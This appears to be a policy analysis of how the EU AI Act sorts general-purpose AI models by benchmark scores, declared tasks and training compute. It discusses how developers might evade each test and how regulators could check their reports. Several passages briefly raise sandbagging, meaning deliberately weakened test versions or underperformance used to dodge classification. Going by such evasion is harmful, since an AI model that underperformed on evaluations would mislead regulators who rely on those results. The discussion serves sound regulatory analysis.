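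Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But METR noted in December that two broader capability indexes had no matching break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses an important source of ability. The seven-fold figure is a good reason to review the EU threshold soon, but a regulator could not use it to calculate a new one.

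Greater efficiency may not bring many more models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues observe that companies have tended to use the savings to train larger models instead of cutting their compute. Efficiency gains matter most for companies with a reason to keep their models small, whether to save money or to avoid the label.

The Commission could revise its guidelines to lower the threshold, but this would also cover old, weak models as well as efficient new ones. A model trained in 2022 with 3 × 10^22 FLOP would then exceed a threshold of 2 × 10^22, although it had not become more capable. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator that lowered the threshold might have to add a condition about when the developer built the model.

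For the upper tier they recommend the opposite change, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to limit the regulator's workload, with reviews twice a year. They could predict only very roughly how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and their estimates for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. They also considered linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The threshold would then update automatically, but developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

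### Two general objections

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made several of these criticisms in 2024, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, while President Biden's executive order was still in force and before the Commission had written its guidelines. As Erben and colleagues summarise her argument, the link between compute and ability was becoming less predictable, since small models often outperformed larger ones. She also thought that the US and EU figures lacked a clear scientific basis and that regulators had not explained how to count compute in newer designs. The thresholds, in her view, ignored data quality and better methods, and a fixed figure would soon be out of date.

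Some of this is out of date, because the Commission has since explained how to count compute and treats all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Hooker's point about small models has become stronger as distillation and longer reasoning have spread. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier because of its abilities. The exception in the guidelines allows similar flexibility at the lower tier, but someone has to notice the model first, which is much harder among thousands of small models than among a few dozen large ones.

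EU law is supposed to be technologically neutral, which means it should not favour one technical way of achieving a result over another. Meyers and colleagues argue that the compute figures abandon this principle by reducing a judgement about what a model can do to a single number. A company that uses a lot of computation to build a capable model takes on duties that a company with an equally capable distilled model may escape. Companies and officials also spend their effort calculating or gaming the number instead of examining the model. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to AI models, are among the CERRE members that supported the project, though CERRE states that its research is independent.

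This objection is more serious for the upper tier, where 10^25 FLOP creates a legal presumption, than for the lower tier, where that tier's compute figure is only indicative.

Meyers and colleagues mention the number of users as an alternative that is technology-neutral, easier to measure and much harder to game. User numbers may be a reasonable guide to risk, but they do not measure generality, because an app that only translates can have millions of users. Disputes over user numbers under the Digital Services Act also suggest that counting users is harder than it seems.

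They expect the upper compute threshold to matter less once the AI Office has enough experience to judge the few companies in that tier individually. They contrast this with EU merger control, where turnover thresholds have stayed useful because so many mergers need sorting. The lower tier of the AI Act is more like merger control, so their comparison supports keeping some simple threshold there.

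### Splitting the work

A company might try to stay under a compute threshold by dividing one large training run into several small ones. The Commission prevents the simplest version of this by counting the large initial training run and all later work by the same provider, or on its behalf, as one model, even after release. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, releases it and later adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP, it has one model with 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

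Meyers and colleagues read this rule as also covering distillation, so a small "student" model would count as the same model as its larger "parent" if the same provider made both. The student of an upper-tier model would then stay in the upper tier. But the Commission also excludes the parent's training from the compute count, even when the two are legally the same model, and it does not explain how the two rules apply together. If Meyers and colleagues are right, two equally capable students could have different legal status because the parent's developer made one and a customer made the other.

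When another company modifies a general-purpose model, it normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original compute because the same retraining takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold.

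Distillation can use far less compute than this threshold. Suppose an open model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If a company fine-tunes the model on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, it uses 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold, though this may greatly improve the model's reasoning. The original developer is still a GPAI provider, but nobody has to document the change.

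If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, its limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other GPAI model. For an original that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the usual limit would be 2 × 10^24. A customer that does not know the original compute faces a limit 60 times lower, so it can become a provider just because the developer kept that figure secret.

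The rule also leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^22. The total of 1.15 × 10^23 is above the threshold, but the original was not a GPAI model and the addition is less than a third of the original compute. The one-third rule applies to models that are already general-purpose, and the guidelines do not specify who, if anyone, is responsible in this case.

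A developer can also avoid the threshold by training separate models and combining them in one product. Three models trained with 8 × 10^22 FLOP each, one for conversation, one for programming and one for images, all fall below the threshold, although together they used 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of such a group, because the group can rarely do anything that none of its members can do alone. This is a good argument if the threshold is meant to measure how advanced a model is, but a weaker one if it is meant to measure generality, because models with different skills can cover more tasks together.

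### Checking what developers report

Compute figures come from the developer, as declared task counts do. In the upper tier, the provider sends its estimate to the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider. Providers in the lower tier don't have to notify the Commission. GPAI providers must record their training compute, training time and energy use and show the records to the AI Office on request, but the exemption for open-source models covers this duty. A company that concludes its model is not general-purpose does not have to record anything.

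For declared training runs, Erben and colleagues would compare the hardware and design estimates with each other and with energy consumption. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that something is wrong, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This would catch large false reports but miss small ones, such as a developer reporting 9 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^23, which is within the normal variation between honest estimates. The comparison also cannot detect a developer that falsifies all its figures consistently.

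Cloud companies' records could provide independent evidence of training compute, but only an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud records. They suggest that developers could volunteer these records as proof of compliance.

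To find undeclared training runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do under money-laundering rules, or keep a register of large computing clusters. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would take about three days to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 42 minutes to reach 10^23. A cluster a hundredth as large would fall below the reporting threshold and could still reach 10^23 FLOP in about three days.

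A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This requires no access to the developer's records and would suit spot checks. But it would wrongly flag a distilled model even if the developer had reported everything correctly, and it would miss an under-reported model if deliberate underperformance lowered its scores.

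Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that record their own activity for inspectors. These could reveal both false reports and hidden runs, but the technology is not ready and would need chipmakers and governments around the world to cooperate. Whistleblowers are a more immediate source of evidence, since an engineer may know about an undeclared training run that left no trace outside the company. The AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

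## How do the three tests sort the same systems, and can they be combined?

Four invented products show where the three tests disagree once each test has a fixed threshold. The benchmark test requires an average ability score of 3.5 on the ADeLe scale, the midpoint of the range that Burden and colleagues assumed. The declared-task test requires ten tasks per system, which is Moës's minimum. The compute test requires more than 10^23 FLOP and a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, leaving aside the Commission's exceptions for now.

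The products are:

- a large chatbot with 400 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens of broad text
- a small chatbot with 3 billion parameters, distilled from a larger model and trained on 5 trillion tokens in all
- a transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and only turns speech into text
- an office bundle of twelve narrow tools, such as a spelling checker and a spam filter, each with its own small model

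Going by the wording of Article 3(63), both chatbots are general-purpose, assuming that the small one does its tasks competently. The transcription model and the bundle are not. If every developer is honest, the tests give these results:

| System | Is it general-purpose? | Benchmark score | Declared tasks | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot | Yes | Yes (4.8) | Yes (40) | Yes (3.6 × 10^25) |
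| Small distilled chatbot | Yes | Yes (3.7) | Yes (15) | No (9 × 10^22) |
| Transcription model | No | No (cannot take instructions) | No (1) | Yes (10^24) |
| Bundle of twelve tools | No | No (cannot take instructions) | Yes (12) | No (at most 5 × 10^21 per tool) |

The benchmark test classifies four systems correctly, but the result depends on the pass mark. The small chatbot's score of 3.7 is about the same as that of DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters, and the chatbot would fail at the pass mark of 4.0 that Burden and colleagues favoured.

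The compute test misses the small chatbot because the compute used to train its teacher model does not count towards the chatbot's total. The chatbot is also only just below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Training it on another 560 billion tokens, about a ninth more, would bring it to the threshold and probably change little about what it can do.

The transcription model is one of the Commission's own examples of a narrow model that meets the compute criterion. The task count classifies it correctly only if the official list does not have a separate entry for each language.

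The bundle exceeds ten tasks because the count adds up the work of twelve unrelated models. The bundle is one system, but the Act's definition applies to each model separately. If the company replaced the twelve models with one language model behind the same twelve buttons, customers might not notice, but the new model would probably be general-purpose. That is a reasonable result for a law about models, since the company could also sell the new model for other uses.

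### When developers want to avoid the label

The results change if each developer does what it can to stay outside the law without badly damaging its product:

| System | Benchmark score | Declared tasks | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot | Yes (a much weaker test version would be easy to expose) | No (declares nine) | Yes (360 times the threshold) |
| Small distilled chatbot | No (submits a version that scores 3.4) | No (declares nine) | No (already below) |
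| Transcription model | No | No | Yes (unless retrained with less than a tenth of the compute) |
| Bundle of twelve tools | No | No (sold as two packages of six) | No |

The large chatbot's developer can avoid only the task count, and an auditor with an ordinary account would find a tenth task within minutes. The developer could fail the benchmark only by submitting a version far worse than the one customers use, and could not plausibly explain away a training run 360 times above the compute threshold.

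The small chatbot escapes all three tests without any change to the product on sale. Its developer submits a slightly weaker version for testing and leaves six tasks off the form, and the chatbot's training compute is already below the threshold. The regulator could still catch this by testing the version on sale or auditing the declaration, but it would first have to suspect a small company with an unremarkable training run.

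The bundle's developer gains little by splitting the package, because the bundle should not have counted as general-purpose AI in the first place. Although the company escapes the law, over-inclusion still inconveniences customers, who now have to buy two packages to get the twelve tools.

### Any one test, or all three

A legislature could combine the three tests. Uuk and colleagues proposed an "any" rule for their four approaches, under which passing one threshold is enough, and a legislature could apply the same rule here. Uuk and colleagues also write that the approaches are "best used holistically", which fits poorly with such a rule. A narrower definition could require a system to pass all three tests, or two of the three.

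| Rule | Systems covered if developers are honest | Systems covered if developers avoid the label |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | All four | Large chatbot, transcription model |
| Two of the three | Both chatbots | Large chatbot |
| All three tests | Large chatbot | None |

With honest developers, the "any" rule covers two products that are not general-purpose, and the "all" rule misses one that is. The "all" rule also fails completely against evasion, because a developer only has to avoid one test, whichever is easiest to avoid. Requiring two passes classifies all four products correctly when developers are honest, and still covers the large chatbot if its developer declares nine tasks. However, four invented products cannot show which rule is most accurate in practice, and a different four could favour another rule.

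Probabilities give a more general picture. Suppose each test misses 20 per cent of general-purpose systems, and the errors are independent, so a miss on one test says nothing about the others. An "any" rule misses a system only if all three tests do:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

An "all" rule catches a system only if every test does, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 per cent of the time, so it misses 48.8 per cent.

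The "any" rule has a low miss rate, but it wrongly covers more fixed-purpose systems than a single test does. Suppose each test also wrongly covers 10 per cent of these systems, again independently. The probability that all three tests exclude a fixed-purpose system is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent, so the rule wrongly covers the other 27.1 per cent.

That rate matters more than it may seem, because most AI products are probably fixed-purpose. Take 1,000 systems of which 50 are general-purpose. The "any" rule correctly covers almost all of the 50, but it also covers about 257 of the other 950:

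| Rule | General-purpose systems missed | Fixed-purpose systems covered | Share of covered systems that are fixed-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 0.8% | 27.1% | 84% |
| Two of the three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 37% |
| All three tests | 48.8% | 0.1% | 4% |

Uuk and colleagues want to exclude narrow systems so that the rules for general-purpose AI can be strict without burdening the makers of simpler products. Under these assumptions, their "any" rule would instead apply mostly to companies that should not be covered, and the legislature would come under pressure to weaken the duties as a result.

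An "any" rule also creates more work for a company that wants to confirm that the law doesn't cover it, because the company must fail every test, including the most expensive. Under an "all" rule, failing one test is enough, so the transcription company could declare its single task and not have to pay for a benchmark.

### Why the errors are not independent

The figure of 0.8 per cent is too optimistic because a system that one test misses is more likely than average to be missed by the others.

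One reason is that benchmark scores and training compute tend to rise together. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which condensed benchmark results into a few measures of capability and found a log-linear relationship with compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount to the score. A model just below the compute threshold is therefore also likely to be close to the pass mark, and one piece of bad luck or a little manipulation is enough for it to fail both tests.

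All three tests can also miss the same system. A versatile model that controls robots would have no suitable ADeLe items to answer, would score zero on a list of language tasks and would fall outside the Commission's compute criterion because it generates neither language nor pictures.

Evasion also causes errors on several tests at once. A manager who decides to keep a model outside the law will probably both leave tasks off the form and submit a weak version for testing.

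Suppose that all three tests miss the same tenth of general-purpose systems, that their errors on the rest are independent, and that each test still misses 20 per cent overall. The "any" rule then misses 10.1 per cent, more than twelve times the earlier figure. The "all" rule misses 36.8 per cent, less than before, because more of the errors fall on the same systems. If the three tests failed on the same systems every time, every rule would miss 20 per cent, the same as each test alone.

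One test can also make up for another's errors. For example, a benchmark may catch the distilled models that a compute threshold misses. A second test is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first, so adding a benchmark to a compute threshold helps more than adding another measure of size, such as the number of parameters.

### The EU's upper tier already combines tests

Regulators can also apply the tests in sequence, starting with the easiest and gathering better evidence only for disputed cases. The AI Act does this for GPAI models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the regulator assesses with technical tools including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 FLOP threshold lets the regulator presume high-impact capabilities without first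 assessing them, but the legal criterion is what the model can do.

A provider that considers its model an exception makes the case in its notification. In its guidelines, the European Commission explains how it will treat such a rebuttal:

- The provider bears the burden of proof.
- It should submit the evidence it has about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results.
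- The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, training data, expected use of tools and context length (how much text it can take in at once).
- The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
- The further a model's compute is above 10^25 FLOP, the more this may count against the provider.

A provider cannot use safety measures to leave the tier, even if they make its model refuse dangerous requests. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing, though it can use the same measures to meet its duties. This rule closes a loophole, because customers or attackers may be able to remove a safeguard while the model keeps the underlying ability.

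In theory, a provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The European Commission's guidelines give no example of such an argument, and a strong one is hard to think of once safety measures are ruled out.

The duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the facts change substantially after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

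A provider may have to notify the Commission before it has a model to test, in which case it has to predict how that model will compare with the most advanced ones. Those models keep improving, and the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, so a rebuttal that fails for one model could succeed for an equally capable model a year later.

The provider also benefits from poor results, so it could sandbag the tests it uses in its rebuttal. The risk is smaller than under a pure benchmark test, because the presumption stands unless the evidence is convincing. Scores that look implausibly low for a training run of that size would probably not help the provider much.

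### Models below the figure

The Commission can also move a GPAI model into the upper tier if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this power, called designation, as a way to account for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must take account of seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

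- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
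- the number of registered end users

This list includes all three kinds of test and the adaptability that Uuk and colleagues proposed. But the Act gives no rule for weighing the criteria, and only the one on reach has a numerical threshold. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This flexibility makes designation hard to game, because a developer cannot aim for a score just below a threshold, but it also prevents a company from working out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

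A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but only if new reasons have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designates a model because the provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply retroactively from when the model met the condition. In an ordinary designation, they start when the Commission informs the provider.

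As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published any decision on a rebuttal or a designation, though providers may still have attempted rebuttals. The current text of the law, on the Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a public, up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not require the Commission to publish its reasoning. Readers of the list could therefore see that a model is in the tier, but not which arguments failed.

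The alert system is also new. The Commission appointed the panel's experts in June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they had contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and several kinds of risk. It does not mention a qualified alert. Mätzler adds that the AI Office now has tools for complaints and whistleblowers, a reporting channel for companies that build on GPAI models, and a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These could help the Office find capable models below the threshold.

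The Commission can use designation to move a model from the lower tier to the upper one, but not to classify a model as general-purpose, so designation does not help with the small distilled chatbot. For that, the Commission has only the exceptions to the 10^23 criterion.

### One score from many benchmarks

To judge a rebuttal or a designation, the Commission needs a way to tell whether a model is among the most advanced. The capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose is one way to do this. To demonstrate it, they ran 33 language models on four public benchmarks:

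- MMLU-Pro, which has knowledge questions with ten possible answers
- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming problems

Hobbhahn and colleagues put the four sets of results on a common scale, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate, and applied principal components analysis. They interpret the first principal component, the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most, as general capability. In their data, it accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between models, and the next two components accounted for 18 and 6 per cent.

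With each benchmark result written as a number from 0 to 1, the formula is:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o's results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a score of 0.98 (0.99 with unrounded weights). Hobbhahn and colleagues used this score as an illustrative threshold, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached it. They called the choice arbitrary and thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. With the earlier o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 would have qualified. A regulator using the scores to rank models would still have to choose the cutoff for the most advanced ones.

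The results also show how a capability score could correct a compute threshold for models on either side of it. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama-3.1-405B, well above the EU's figure, but the model scored only 0.52. If GPT-4o had been the official reference, Meta could have cited that score in a rebuttal. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's figure. But it scored 1.83, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would have been a candidate for designation.

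The four benchmarks had nearly equal influence, between 23 and 26 per cent each, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that averages the results. This version would be easier to explain to a company or a court.

They tested how stable the ranking was by leaving out one benchmark at a time and comparing the results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Leaving out 20 of the 33 models at random hardly changed the order (tau averaged 0.98). Even with a stable ranking, the legal result could change for models close to the line. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond would have taken it past GPT-4o.

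Some of the underlying results are plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73 per cent on the hardest mathematics problems, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 8 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault with R1, warn that there may be others and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. The exercise still shows that a badly run test can make a capable model look weak, whether by accident or on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the provider's stated method, the regulator's result should take precedence.

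To limit costs, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and one that passes would go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, which would include long programming and machine-learning tasks that the trial left out. In their data, 19 of the 33 models would have stopped at the first stage. R1, which scored 49.9 per cent, was one of them, so a faulty first test would have kept it from taking any of the later ones.

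The benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions would need updating every six months. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer distinguished between the leading models.

As a definition of general-purpose AI, the score would have the same weakness as Burden and colleagues' ranking of language models, which is that a weak but versatile model scores low. Hobbhahn and colleagues also leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

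### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on a different single measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

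Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss:

Perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, which means its next-token predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is incomplete and easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose benefits perplexity does not capture. A company could then stay within the limit while its models kept getting more capable, much as a developer can use distillation to stay below a compute threshold.

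The proposal is meant to restrain the most capable models in the world, and nobody disputes that those are general-purpose. A definition of general-purpose AI also has to classify products such as the small chatbot and the transcription model. Perplexity would be little help with them, because even a narrow model can be very good at predicting its own kind of data.
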